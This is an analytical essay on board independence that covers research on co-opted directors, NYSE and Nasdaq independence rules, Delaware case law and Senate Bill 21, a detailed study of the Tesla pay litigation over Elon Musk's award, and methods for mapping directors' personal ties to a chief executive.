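The figures in brackets compare each estimate with its margin of error, and values beyond about 2 are conventionally significant. Only the pay result is clearly significant. Its size is hard to believe, since a coefficient of 0.84 means that a fully co-opted board would pay about 2.3 times as much as one with no co-opted directors. The method also assumes that Co-option at the noncompliant companies stopped varying after 2002 for the reasons it had varied before, even though their chief executives continued to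 gain or lose influence for another eight years.

Guo and Masulis (2019), in *Board Structure and Monitoring*, studied the same reforms and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They matched noncompliant companies with similar compliant ones and measured how much more likely it was that the chief executive was dismissed when stock performance fell from the 75th to the 25th percentile. At companies without an independent majority, this increase was 1.5 percentage points before the rules and grew by a further 2.4 points afterwards, relative to the compliant companies. The change was similar at companies that had to set up a fully independent nominating committee, and larger if the chief executive had sat on the old committee.

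So boards that took on many directors under a sitting chief executive became quicker to dismiss chief executives for poor performance. Both studies can be right, because a new independent director may be tougher than the insider he or she replaces but softer than an independent director who predates the chief executive. But Guo and Masulis also report that 95% of the companies without an independent majority lacked a fully independent nominating committee. At these companies, many of the directors whom Coles and colleagues count as co-opted joined just as the chief executive was losing a formal role in choosing them. The reforms are therefore a poor test of what happens when chief executives pick directors, and I would put more weight on Guo and Masulis for the reforms' effect on dismissals.

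### What an arrival date leaves out

Any chief executive who stays long enough will have a highly co-opted board, because directors retire. To account for this, Coles and colleagues repeated their tests with Residual Co-option. Their pay and investment results held, and tenure alone predicted neither higher pay nor higher investment. But tenure alone weakened the link between returns and dismissal much as Co-option had, and the dismissal result was no longer significant when they used Residual Co-option and let other features of the board affect that link too. A score of 0.8 is therefore informative after three years in office but much less so after twelve.

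The dismissal data have another weakness. Companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive, so Coles and colleagues counted a departure as forced if the person was under 60. This method includes some people who left for better jobs and excludes anyone the board pushed out at 60 or older. The age cutoff could produce part of the finding, because chief executives with highly co-opted boards have usually served longer and are probably older, so more of their dismissals would go uncounted.

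Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover*, estimated how often chief executives leave when performance is very good and attributed any departures above that rate to worse performance, without sorting departures into forced and voluntary. By this method, close to half of all departures were due to performance, whereas earlier studies had classed 20% as forced. The rate of departures due to performance held steady through much of a chief executive's tenure and fell only for the longest-serving. Co-option rises from the first years, so if co-opted directors gave strong protection, the rate should have started falling sooner. This evidence against the protection story is indirect, though, because Jenter and Lewellen's summary does not break the results down by Co-option.

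The most basic problem is that a director's start date does not show who chose them. A hostile shareholder's nominee who wins a seat counts as co-opted, even if the chief executive opposed them. Executives had recommended only a minority of the directors whose source Ferri and colleagues could identify, so many co-opted directors probably reached the board some other way. Coles and colleagues found that Co-option had a correlation of only 0.11 with Shivdasani and Yermack's measure of whether the chief executive had a formal role in nominations. Their results held after they controlled for that measure, so Co-option captures something that measure does not, but not necessarily the chief executive's choice.

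Appointments around a change of chief executive are especially hard to classify. According to *CEO Power and Board Dynamics*, about a third of the board turns over when a new chief executive arrives, with an average of 3.6 directors leaving and about 3.5 joining. The outgoing chief executive, the old board or the new chief executive may have picked the replacements, and a few weeks' difference in dates can determine whether they count as co-opted. The measure also assumes that a single person took office on a known date, so it would need adapting for a company managed by AI systems.

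An assessor can correct for some of this by comparing the score with those of other chief executives of similar tenure, excluding directors whom a shareholder proposed, and looking up the recorded source of the rest. For a past decision, such as a pay award, the relevant board is the one that made it, which may differ from the board listed in the latest proxy statement.

### Later studies and the case for co-opted boards

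Researchers have since linked Co-option to many outcomes, most of them bad. Hasan and Miah (2025), in *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, reviewed 30 articles and concluded that most found that co-opted boards reduce a company's value. However, a few of the articles use "co-option" in a political sense, including one about local elites in Sierra Leone, and only 17 of the 30 tried to separate cause from effect. About 70% covered the United States, often using the same companies, measure and 2002 reforms, so the review covers fewer than 30 independent tests.

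Evidence from outside the United States is scarcer. Hasan and Miah describe a 2023 study of Australian pension funds by Yang and colleagues, in which only independent trustees who had not been co-opted were associated with better returns and lower fees. The sample was small, but the result is consistent with the American one despite the very different setting.

Recent American findings are mostly similar. In a sample of 5,585 company-years from 2012 to 2022, Miah, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Co-opted Boards and Anti-Takeover Provisions in US Firms*, found that companies whose boards were more co-opted had more anti-takeover provisions, which make a hostile bid harder. The link was stronger at companies that performed poorly and at those that paid executives and directors more than their industry's average. An earlier study in Hasan and Miah's review had found fewer such provisions at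 companies with co-opted boards, perhaps because a chief executive with a friendly board needs them less. Entrenchment could explain either result, so neither is strong evidence for it.

*Co-Opted Directors and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) links Co-option to weaker environmental and diversity programs, especially under powerful chief executives. In *Co-opted Boards and the Obfuscation of Financial Reports*, Tunyi, Hussain and colleagues examined 9,620 annual reports and found that Co-option partly explained how unclear they were, most of all at companies with less able managers.

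The argument for co-opted boards is that they might encourage useful risks because they react less to poor results. A chief executive who expects to lose the job after one bad year will avoid research that may fail. Nguyen, Vu and Yin (2021), in *The bright side of co-opted boards*, studied 1,709 American companies from 1996 to 2009 and found that one more co-opted director went with 0.19 more patents a year at a typical company. The link came mainly from co-opted independent directors. For co-opted directors as a whole, it was weak and depended on how the researchers measured it.

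Chintrakarn, Jiraporn and colleagues (2016), in *Do co-opted directors mitigate managerial myopia?*, found that co-opted boards spent more on research and development. But a reply listed in East Carolina University's *Department of Finance Published Work* looked at what the research produced and found that co-opted directors let managers put too much money into inefficient projects, which reduced output. This conflicts with the patent results, and the two studies would need a common measure of output to resolve the conflict.

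Studies of financial reporting disagree as well. *Co-opted boards and earnings management* (2023) found that managers with more co-opted boards massaged their reported profits less, presumably because missing a target was less dangerous for them. But Hasan and Miah also cite a 2018 study by Cassell and colleagues in which companies with more co-opted audit committees were more likely to misstate their accounts. The results may differ because of which directors were co-opted, since the audit committee is the part of the board that checks the figures.

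Coles and colleagues found preliminary signs that Co-option was associated with higher market value at companies that depend heavily on research or on managers' specialized knowledge, but they held those results back for further work. At such a company, a board's patience after a bad year is easier to defend if the directors approved the risky project beforehand and wrote down what would count as failure. Without such a record, researchers cannot tell from the data whether a board was patient or captured by the executive.

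## Applying the formal tests of independence

A co-opted director can pass every formal test of independence, because the tests cover a director's ties but not when the director joined the board or who proposed the appointment. American stock exchanges use bright-line tests, which disqualify a director on a fixed fact, such as a payment above a set sum. Delaware's courts have instead made a contextual inquiry, examining all of a director's ties to decide whether that person could judge a particular matter impartially. In 2025 Delaware changed its law to make directors who pass the exchange tests harder to challenge in court.

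### The exchange rules

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq require a majority of a company's directors to be independent. To qualify, a director must have none of the ties that the exchange lists as disqualifying, and the board must also consider the director independent. Under the NYSE rules, the board must affirmatively determine that the director has no material relationship with the company, either directly or through another organization. Under Nasdaq's Rule 5605, a director is not independent if the board thinks a relationship would interfere with his or her independent judgment.

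| Tie | NYSE | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|
| Director's own job at the company | Disqualifies until three years after leaving | Same |
| Relative's job at the company | Disqualifies if the relative is an executive officer, or was within three years | Same |
| Pay from the company, apart from board fees | More than $120,000 in any twelve months of the last three years, to the director or a relative | Same |
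| Role at a firm that does business with the company | Director is an employee, or relative is an executive officer | Director or relative is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer |
| Limit on that business in any one year | Greater of $1 million or 2% of the other firm's revenue, over three years | Greater of $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, over three years and the current one |
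| Company's gifts to a charity the director runs | No limit, but the company must disclose large gifts | Same limit as for business payments |

Both exchanges also disqualify partners of the company's outside auditor and anyone who worked on its audit in the last three years. Relatives include spouses, parents, children, siblings, in-laws and anyone who shares the director's home, apart from domestic staff. Cousins and former spouses don't count. Nasdaq has generally stopped counting stepchildren who live elsewhere, according to Gunster's *Nasdaq Amends Definition of Family Member*.

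A director who serves as interim chief executive can count as independent again once a permanent one takes over. Nasdaq allows this only if the interim service lasted no more than a year, while the NYSE sets no time limit.

### One director, two answers

Helen Marsh, a hypothetical director, left a job at the company four years ago. The company pays her $110,000 a year for consulting and employs her brother as an engineer for $180,000. She is now chief operating officer of a supplier that has $100 million in revenue and sold the company $3 million of parts last year. Her family and the family of the company's chief executive have vacationed together for twenty years.

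Marsh's old job is outside the three-year limit, her consulting fee is below $120,000, and neither exchange counts a relative's pay for a job below executive rank. But the exchanges set different limits for the supplier. The NYSE limit is 2% of the supplier's revenue, or $2 million, so Marsh is not independent under NYSE rules. The Nasdaq limit is 5%, or $5 million, so she passes Nasdaq's bright-line test, and the board may call her independent if it decides that her ties would not affect her judgment.

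Nasdaq is not always the more lenient exchange. When the company buys from a firm with annual revenue *R*, the limits are

NYSE: the greater of $1 million and 0.02*R*
Nasdaq: the greater of $200,000 and 0.05*R*

The NYSE and Nasdaq limits are equal when the recipient's revenue is $20 million. Below that, Nasdaq's is stricter. If Marsh ran a consulting firm with $4 million in revenue and the company paid it $500,000, she would fail Nasdaq's test, where the limit is $200,000, but pass the NYSE's. The gap between the limits is wider if her firm is a customer, because the listed company is then the recipient. If that company had $10 billion in revenue, her firm could spend up to $500 million a year there without exceeding Nasdaq's limit.

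Neither list covers the vacations. The board may consider them when it makes its own finding, but some of its members may owe their seats to the chief executive too. Companies must at least describe in the proxy statement, by category, the relationships the board considered in finding a director independent. This description is often more useful to an assessor than the finding itself.

### Which ties have counted in Delaware

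Delaware courts often examine independence when a shareholder sues on the company's behalf. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so the shareholder must show that at least half of the directors could not consider the claim impartially. *Ayers v. Foley* (Will, 2026) sets out the current test, under which directors cannot be impartial if they gained personally from the alleged wrong, face a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lack independence from someone who gained from it or faces such liability. A director may therefore be independent for one decision and not for another.

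In the Oracle case (2003), two directors investigated whether colleagues, including the chief executive, Larry Ellison, had traded on inside information, and recommended dropping the suit. Both investigators were professors at Stanford. One of the accused directors also taught there and had once taught one of the investigators. Another was a major donor to the university, and Ellison had discussed making large gifts to it. The investigators had tenure and did not depend on any of these people for money. Strine, the judge, nevertheless ruled that they had not proved their independence, because it is hard to accuse a colleague or a benefactor of one's university of serious wrongdoing. He later ruled for Ellison on the merits, so an investigator's lack of independence does not mean that there was wrongdoing.

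A year later, in Beam v. Stewart, the Delaware Supreme Court held that evidence of friendship was not enough to cast doubt on directors' independence. Martha Stewart controlled about 94% of the votes at her company, and a shareholder argued that her fellow directors were too close to her to consider suing her. The evidence included a wedding reception and a magazine article about her friendship with one director. The court required facts suggesting that a director would rather risk his or her reputation than the relationship. The two cases came out differently in large part because of the burden of proof. Oracle's committee had to show that it was independent, while the shareholder in Beam had to allege detailed facts showing that Stewart's directors were not.

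In Sandys v. Pincus (2016), the Delaware Supreme Court doubted the independence of a director of the games company Zynga because she and her husband co-owned a private plane with its founder, Mark Pincus. The court reasoned that few people share a plane without being very close friends. It also doubted the independence of two directors from a venture capital firm that had invested in Zynga and in a company co-founded by Pincus's wife. Zynga's own board had not classed those two as independent under Nasdaq's rules, and the court saw little reason to reach a different conclusion.

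Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) depended on whether a director's gratitude to the chief executive's family compromised his independence. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people, a shareholder sued the company's executives and directors. The director had worked there for 28 years, starting as an assistant to the chief executive's father and rising to chief financial officer. The family had also helped raise money for a college building that bore his name. A lower court had thought him independent, partly because he had once voted against letting the chief executive remain chairman as well. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, since suing someone is a much more serious step than opposing them in a governance vote. The exchange tests would generally ignore a job that ended more than three years ago, even though the loyalty it creates can last longer.

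### Senate Bill 21

Delaware enacted Senate Bill 21 in March 2025, after Tesla and several other companies had moved their legal homes to other states. The bill rewrote Section 144 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, which protects conflicted transactions from legal challenge if, for example, informed, disinterested directors approve them in good faith.

Courts must now presume that a listed company's director is disinterested in a transaction if the director is not a party to it and the board has found that he or she meets the exchange's independence criteria. A challenger can rebut this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing that the director has a material interest in the transaction, or a material relationship with someone who does. Any kind of relationship can be material if it would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity, so friendship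 still counts in principle.

The exchange criteria mostly measure ties to the company, not to the chief executive personally. When a controlling stockholder is involved in a transaction, the board must also apply the criteria to directors' ties to that stockholder, as if the stockholder were the company. The board does not have to do this for a chief executive or founder with a small stake. A director can therefore gain the presumption in a dispute about the chief executive's pay even though the bright-line rules covered few of the director's ties to the chief executive.

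Under the revised section, if a person with a material interest in a transaction nominated or voted for a director, that is not, of itself, evidence that the director is not disinterested. The Delaware Supreme Court had already taken much the same view in 1984, in Aronson v. Lewis. A challenger can still cite the nomination alongside other facts. An assessor judging a whole board outside litigation has no reason to ignore a pattern of nominations by the chief executive.

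### The constitutional challenge and the first rulings

According to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*, Clearway Energy shareholder Thomas Rutledge challenged SB 21 in a suit over a $117 million asset purchase involving the company's controlling stockholder. He argued that the law unlawfully limited the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, and eliminated shareholders' existing claims. The law applies to earlier transactions, except where a suit was pending on or before February 17, 2025.

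On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026), the provisions at issue were the protection from liability and the retroactive date. The ruling therefore left open how courts should apply the presumption about directors.

The June case of Ayers v. Foley concerned stock worth $50 million that the title insurer Fidelity National Financial had given its founder and chairman, William Foley, to keep him for three more years. Foley had asked for $60 million. The shareholder who sued needed to disqualify six of the eleven directors, and Foley counted as one of the six. The shareholder conceded that five others were independent of Foley, so he had to disqualify all of the remaining five.

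Three of those five sat with Foley on the boards of other companies linked to him. They also held small stakes in the company that owned the Vegas Golden Knights, a hockey team he co-owned, and two of them had invested alongside him in European soccer clubs. The shareholder called such an investment more exclusive than sharing a private plane, an evident reference to Zynga. Will was not persuaded, because the shareholder had not given the terms of the investments, shown how much money the directors had at risk, or explained how Foley could use the stakes to influence them. The shareholder also had not shown that a decade of board fees mattered to people who were already successful. Will held that the facts must be significant as well as specific, and that many trivial ties do not add up to a material one.

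She also applied the presumption to whether the board could consider a lawsuit, as well as to the protection of conflicted transactions. *Delaware's First Read on the DGCL Section 144 Safe Harbor*, a practitioner article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that this makes it materially harder to challenge a listed company's directors early in a case.

The compensation committee also awarded each non-employee director a special $100,000 grant at the October 2024 meeting where it first approved Foley's stock. The presumption did not protect the directors, because they were parties to the award. Will let the claim over these grants proceed against the committee members who had approved them, even though the same members counted as independent when they approved Foley's $50 million award.

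Other defendants have since benefited from the new law. On December 4, 2026, a judge dismissed a challenge to the private equity firm Silver Lake's purchase of the software company Zuora, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court tosses stockholder challenge to Silver Lake's Zuora deal* (2026). Silver Lake had made the deal conditional on approval by an independent committee and a majority of the minority shareholders. Law360's *Del. Chancery Axes Student Loan Co. 'Unfair' Lender Deal Suit* reports that the statute also protected a financing that will give two hedge funds control of the lender MPower.

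Judges still examine whether committees act independently, however. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that the Court of Chancery blocked a plan to preserve the voting control of Cloudflare's founders. The court thought the shareholders might well be able to show that the special committee had been trying to please the founders rather than serve the company.

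The presumption would not have affected every older case. Blue Bell was not a listed company, and Zynga's board had not found the two venture capitalists independent. It could have made a difference to the plane's co-owner, if the board had classed her as independent. It might also have helped Oracle's professors, who lost because they had to prove their own independence.

### Certainty and missed ties

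Bright-line tests are easy to apply. A company can send its directors a questionnaire each year, and investors know the result before they vote. A contextual inquiry usually begins after a disputed decision and takes a long time. The shareholder in Ayers waited twenty months after Foley's grant for a ruling on whether his case could proceed. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments* welcomes the certainty the new law gives companies making deals, though a law firm that advises such companies would naturally value that.

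Fixed limits can also exclude directors who are independent and admit directors who are not. NYSE's rule can disqualify a junior employee of a large supplier, even one who has never seen the contract, while a director who receives $119,000 in consulting fees every year passes. The Delaware inquiry can take account of a shared plane or an old debt of gratitude, but only if someone finds out about it, and shareholders rarely know the terms of a private investment. Senate Bill 21 made such ties harder to discover by narrowing the company records that shareholders can normally inspect, although those records still include directors' independence questionnaires.

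The new law saves litigation costs by relying more on the board's own finding that a director is independent, but that finding is a weak safeguard if the chief executive helped choose the board. An assessor should treat failing the stock exchange's test as good evidence that a director is not independent, but should investigate further if the director passes.

### Do formally independent boards perform better?

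Bhagat and Black (2002), in *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, studied 934 large American companies. Unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, but Bhagat and Black found no sign that this improved the companies' performance. However, a company's performance also affects who joins its board, as in Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model, so simple comparisons can make independence look worse than it is.

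Later researchers looked for differences in independence that did not result from a company's own performance. In *The Supply of Corporate Directors and Board Independence*, Knyazeva, Knyazeva and Masulis (2013) used the number of potential directors living near a company's headquarters. Except among the largest companies, those with more candidates nearby had more independent boards, and they concluded that independence raised both market value and operating performance. This conclusion holds only if a large local supply of executives helps a company solely through its board. That is doubtful, because the same city probably also has better managers to hire.

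Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, used the reforms of the early 2000s, which forced some companies to add outside directors, to measure how such directors affect performance. On average, the additions made little difference. But performance improved at companies that outsiders could easily learn about and worsened at companies that were hard to learn about, judged by measures such as how many analysts followed the company and how closely their forecasts agreed.

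Evidence on particular tasks is more favorable. Weisbach's *Outside Directors and CEO Turnover* (1988) found that boards dominated by outsiders were more likely to replace a chief executive after poor results, which agrees with what Guo and Masulis found after the 2002 reforms. But a board can dismiss failing executives promptly and still contribute little in ordinary years.

The result from Duchin and colleagues may explain why formal independence has a small average effect. A director with no ties to a complicated company usually knows little about it at first and has to rely on the chief executive for most information. An assessor should therefore find out whether independent directors have sources of information that management does not control, such as private meetings with the auditor or direct access to staff.

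## Working through the findings on Tesla's directors

In January 2018, six Tesla directors approved a pay plan for the chief executive, Elon Musk, worth up to $55.8 billion. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine shares, sued that June. Few disputes about a board's independence reach trial, but this one did, so the directors had to hand over emails and testify under oath about their friendships and finances. The judge, Kathleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery, ruled for Tornetta. *Tornetta v. Musk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) reproduces her opinion. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the pay plan in December 2025 without deciding whether she was right about the directors.

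### Why it mattered whether Musk was in control

Delaware courts normally defer to a board's decisions on pay. They stop deferring when a controlling stockholder is on the other side of the deal, because directors may fear or favor someone with that much power. They then apply entire fairness review, their strictest standard, and the defendants must prove that the deal was fair.

To assess the process, the court looks at who started the transaction, who set its timing and terms, how the two sides negotiated, and what the directors and shareholders knew when they approved it. To assess the price, it asks whether the company got a fair exchange. It judges the two together, so a bad process can cast doubt on a price that might otherwise look defensible.

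Musk held 21.9% of Tesla's stock, less than a majority. But a minority holder can count as controlling if he dominates a particular transaction, and the judge found that Musk had dominated the 2018 award. She relied on his stake, his positions as chief executive and chairman, his unusual personal standing at the company, his ties to the directors, and the way the award came about. The directors' independence therefore helped decide which side had to prove its case. Senate Bill 21 has since set a minimum of one-third of the votes for this kind of control, so a holder with Musk's 2018 stake would no longer qualify.

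### The directors one by one

Tesla's board had nine members. Musk and his brother Kimbal did not vote on the award, and a third director, Steve Jurvetson, was on leave. The other six approved it. Four of them, Ira Ehrenpreis, Antonio Gracias, Brad Buss and Robyn Denholm, formed the compensation committee.

| Director | Ties to Musk | How the court treated them |
|---|---|---|
| Ehrenpreis, committee chair | Had known Musk for 15 years and invested in his other companies | Not independent |
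| Gracias | Business dealings going back 20 years, large gains from Musk's companies, regular vacations with Musk's family | Not independent; the closest ties of the six |
| Buss | Former finance chief of SolarCity, which Musk chaired; owed much of his wealth to the two companies | Money counted against his independence |
| Denholm | Most of her wealth came from her pay as a Tesla director | Money counted against her independence |
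| James Murdoch | A friend whose family had vacationed with Musk's before he joined the board | Friendship counted against his independence |
| Linda Johnson Rice | Had joined the board in 2017 | No comparable finding |

Ehrenpreis and Gracias had the kind of overlapping ties to Musk that Delaware courts had found disqualifying in the Oracle and Zynga cases. A court might excuse an investment or a vacation if it were the only tie. But Gracias had a friendship, a fortune and two decades of business that all depended on staying on good terms with Musk.

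The finding about Denholm is more novel because it does not depend on friendship. In 2021 and 2022 she made about $280 million by selling part of the stock that Tesla had given her for serving on the board, and she described the money as "life-changing". The exchange tests ignore board fees, so this money did not affect her formal independence. Most of the gain came from the enormous rise in Tesla's stock after the 2018 vote, and she could not have known how large the gain would be when she approved the award. But her options were already valuable by then, and a director in her position had a strong reason to want to stay on the board.

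An assessor who relied on arrival dates would have missed the worst conflicts. Musk became chief executive in 2008, and five of the nine directors joined after that, which gives a Co-option of about 0.56. Gracias and Ehrenpreis were the only supposedly independent directors who joined before he became chief executive, but Musk had chaired the board and been Tesla's main investor since 2004. When a founder or large shareholder later becomes chief executive, the relevant date is when that person first gained influence.

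### Who set the terms and the timetable

In April 2017 Musk called Ehrenpreis and proposed an award that would grow with each $50 billion added to Tesla's market value. The final plan kept that structure. It had twelve parts, each giving Musk options to buy stock equal to 1% of the company once Tesla met both a market value target and a revenue or profit target.

Ehrenpreis and Gracias did most of the committee's work on the plan, together with Tesla's managers. One of those managers, general counsel Todd Maron, had been Musk's divorce lawyer. Maron carried messages between Musk and the committee and drafted many of the documents that the defendants later cited as proof of a fair process. The judge found it unclear which side Maron thought he was on.

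Musk also controlled the pace. The board or the committee met ten times about the plan, and he changed the timetable or the terms just before six of those meetings. In November 2017 he reduced the share of the company he was asking for, though nobody had pressed him to. At trial he described this as "me negotiating against myself".

The directors' own accounts were perhaps the most damaging evidence. Ehrenpreis testified that he and Musk had not been on different sides, and Gracias said there had been no negotiation from opposing positions. Neither man thought this was improper. A board can reasonably cooperate with its chief executive on strategy, but their interests conflict on pay.

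The committee obtained some terms that restricted Musk. He had to hold the stock for five years after exercising his options, and he had to remain in a senior role for the award to keep vesting. The court gave these terms little weight. The holding period, for instance, lowered the cost that Tesla had to report for the award, so the board had a reason to want it apart from bargaining. The committee also skipped the usual comparison with pay at similar companies. The plan was about 250 times the median award at Tesla's peers and 33 times Musk's previous award, which was the nearest comparison.

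### What shareholders were not told

Tesla let shareholders other than Musk and his brother decide whether the plan would take effect. In March 2018 they approved it with 73% of their votes cast, according to Stites & Harbison's *Second Time’s No Charm*. Under Delaware law, a vote like that can move the burden of proof to the suing shareholder, but only if the voters had all the important facts.

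The proxy statement described the members of the compensation committee as independent and left out the ties that the trial later uncovered. It also described a process led by the committee, without mentioning that Musk had proposed the basic terms to Ehrenpreis at the start. The judge held that the stockholder vote was not fully informed, so the burden of proof stayed with the defendants.

Some of those investors would surely have voted the same way with full disclosure, since Musk's closeness to his directors was well known in 2018. But the law does not require a challenger to show that disclosure would have changed the result, and investors who believe a committee has bargained hard have less reason to examine the price themselves.

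### The case for the award

The defense's best argument was that shareholders stood to gain far more than the award would cost them. For the whole award to vest, Tesla's market value had to rise more than tenfold, by nearly $600 billion. At its maximum, the award was worth about 9% of that increase. Musk would get no salary and, if Tesla missed every target, no stock. Tesla met every target by January 2024, so anyone who had held the stock throughout had done extremely well.

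The judge answered that Musk's existing stake already gave him a powerful incentive. With 21.9% of the stock, he stood to gain almost $11 billion from each $50 billion rise in Tesla's value, even without an award. He had also said he did not intend to leave. The directors wanted to keep his attention on Tesla rather than on SpaceX, his rocket company, but Business Law Today's *Del. Court of Chancery Orders Rescission of Musk’s $55.8B Tesla Compensation Plan* notes that the plan did not require him to spend any particular amount of time on Tesla. The court also questioned how ambitious the targets were, because Tesla's projections from about the same time suggested it would probably meet most of them if its business plan succeeded.

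Tesla's later growth did not settle the question either, because the defendants had not shown that the plan caused Musk's efforts or that his efforts alone caused the growth. That criticism is fair, but any company would find it very hard to prove such things about an executive. The burden of proof probably mattered more to the finding on price than to the finding on process, where the directors' own testimony had considerably weakened the defense.

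The court canceled Musk's entire award, but Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery’s Rescission of Elon Musk’s US$55.8 Billion* notes that the court ordered no damages against the directors who had negotiated and recommended it.

### The second vote and the appeal

In June 2024, Tesla asked its shareholders to ratify the same award and attached the court's opinion to the proxy statement, so voters could read about every tie the judge had found. About 72% of the votes cast, again excluding the Musk brothers' shares, were in favor. The result is good evidence that most shareholders were content to pay Musk despite the directors' conflicts. It is weaker evidence about the 2018 bargain, because by 2024 Musk had already done the work and had publicly threatened to develop artificial intelligence outside Tesla unless he got more voting power.

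That December, McCormick refused to change her ruling. She held that the defendants could not reverse a trial loss with evidence they created afterward, and that a shareholder vote alone could not validate a deal with a controlling stockholder. She also found errors in the new proxy statement, which overstated the legal effect of the vote.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed her decision on December 19, 2025, restoring the award and granting $1 in nominal damages. According to Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*, the court saw three possible grounds for reversal: that entire fairness was the wrong standard, that the second vote had ratified the award, or that cancellation was the wrong remedy. It chose the third because it was the narrowest.

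Cancellation is meant to put both sides back where they started, but Musk had worked for six years and met every target, and nobody could return that work to him. Fenwick's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission* adds that the lower court had wrongly made the defendants responsible for proposing other remedies. The justices also cut the fee for Tornetta's lawyers from $345 million to about $54.5 million.

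On the directors' conduct, the justices reported only "varying views on the liability determination" (quoted in O'Connell, 2025, *Current Month (December 2025)*). Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's Tesla Compensation* confirms that they did not address whether Musk had controlled the transaction or whether entire fairness applied. At least one justice presumably doubted the finding of liability, but the phrase leaves unclear how many did, and whether their doubts concerned Musk's control, the directors or the price.

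The appeal therefore did not clear Tesla's directors, but the trial ruling is not settled law on what makes a director independent either. The underlying facts are better established than either ruling's conclusions. Evidence of the vacations, the investments, the $280 million and the April telephone call comes largely from the directors' testimony and Tesla's records, and the parties mostly argued about what those facts implied. An assessor can rely on them and still disagree with the judge about a particular director, such as Denholm. The case cannot show how often other boards behave this way, since very few have a chief executive with Musk's stake and following.

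### Texas and the 2025 award

Within hours of the January 2024 ruling, Musk announced a Tesla shareholder vote on moving the company's legal home to Texas. Shareholders approved the move at the same June meeting that ratified his pay. A Texas law of May 2025 lets listed companies require shareholders to hold a minimum stake, of up to 3%, before suing on the company's behalf, and Tesla adopted the full 3% within days. In August 2026, Prior valued Musk's roughly 20% holding at $200 billion (*Elon Musk's 20% Stake In Tesla*, 2026), which means 3% of Tesla costs about $30 billion. Under this rule, Tornetta could not have brought his case with his nine shares, and few investors other than the largest institutions could bring one now.

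In November 2025 shareholders approved a much larger award. It could give Musk up to about 424 million more shares, worth roughly $1 trillion, if Tesla's market value reaches $8.5 trillion and the company meets targets for profits and products such as robots and driverless taxis. More than 75% of the votes cast were in favor, but this time Musk could vote his own shares, then about 15% of the total, so the figure is not comparable with the 73% in 2018.

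A committee of two directors, Denholm and Kathleen Wilson-Thompson, negotiated the 2025 award. Wilson-Thompson, a former human resources executive, joined the board after the 2018 vote. The board then again had nine members, five of whom had been directors in January 2018: the Musk brothers, Denholm, Ehrenpreis and Murdoch. The other four were Wilson-Thompson; JB Straubel, a co-founder of Tesla and its former technology chief; Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb; and Jack Hartung, a former president of the restaurant chain Chipotle. Co-option had risen to 0.67. Ehrenpreis, whom the court had found too close to Musk, was the only formally independent director who had joined before Musk became chief executive.

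Shareholders re-elected Musk and Denholm on December 3, 2026. Denholm's new term runs through 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). She also chairs the special committee considering a merger with SpaceX, which Musk runs too. Anadolu Agency's *Tesla Yönetim Kurulu Başkanı, SpaceX ile birleşme konusunda henüz anlaşmaya varılmadığını söyledi* (2026) reports that she told the meeting the two companies had not reached an agreement and might never do so.

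A merger with SpaceX would raise the same problem as the 2018 award, because Musk would again have an interest on both sides. *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the chair of Tesla's pay committee sits on SpaceX's board and that a merger would make Musk's awards pay out quickly. Any deal would need the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, which is a demanding threshold. However, *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the SEC has cleared a program that automatically votes retail investors' shares with the board. If the merger goes to a vote, Tesla should at least disclose in the proxy statement who first proposed the terms and who set the timetable, the two facts it left out about the 2018 award.

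## Finding personal ties and reciprocal board seats

A lawsuit revealed the Tesla directors' vacations and shared investments, but most assessors have only public records. Those records still show where people worked and studied, which charities they help run and which other boards they sit on. Deciding which of these ties matter is harder, because many senior executives and directors have some connection to one another.

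### Mapping the ties

An assessor can start by listing, with dates, every employer, university, club, charity and board in the chief executive's biography, then do the same for each director and look for matches. Proxy statements often cover only the last five years of a director's career, so the search usually has to go further back.

| Tie | Where to look | What makes it stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
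| Former employer | Old proxy statements and annual reports | Both worked there at the same time, ideally in the same unit |
| University | Alumni magazines, donor lists | They graduated at about the same time |
| Club or charity | Trustee lists in American charities' tax returns | Both helped to run it |
| Home region or military service | Biographical directories, local newspapers | Same small town or same unit |
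| Other boards | Other companies' proxy statements | They served together, or one of them is chief executive there |
| Mutual friend or colleague | The finished map | The third person is close to both |

Two people who worked for General Electric twenty years apart may never have met. Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, therefore counted a shared university as a tie only if the director and the chief executive had graduated within a year of each other. They counted a shared club or charity only if both were officers or directors of it. They could not require the two to have overlapped there, because their database lacked the start date for about half of these roles.

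On these strict definitions, about 16% of outside directors in a given year had a tie to the chief executive: 9% had one through a past job, 7% through a club or charity, and only 0.5% through university. An assessor with limited time should therefore start with employment histories.

### Counting social ties against independence

Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, asked how many Fortune 100 boards would still be independent if social ties counted. Using data from 1996 to 2005, they checked whether directors shared a university, military service, a home region, an academic field or an industry with the chief executive. By the conventional standard, which requires most directors to have no financial or family tie to the chief executive or the company, 87% of boards were independent. Only 62% were independent when those directors also had to be socially independent.

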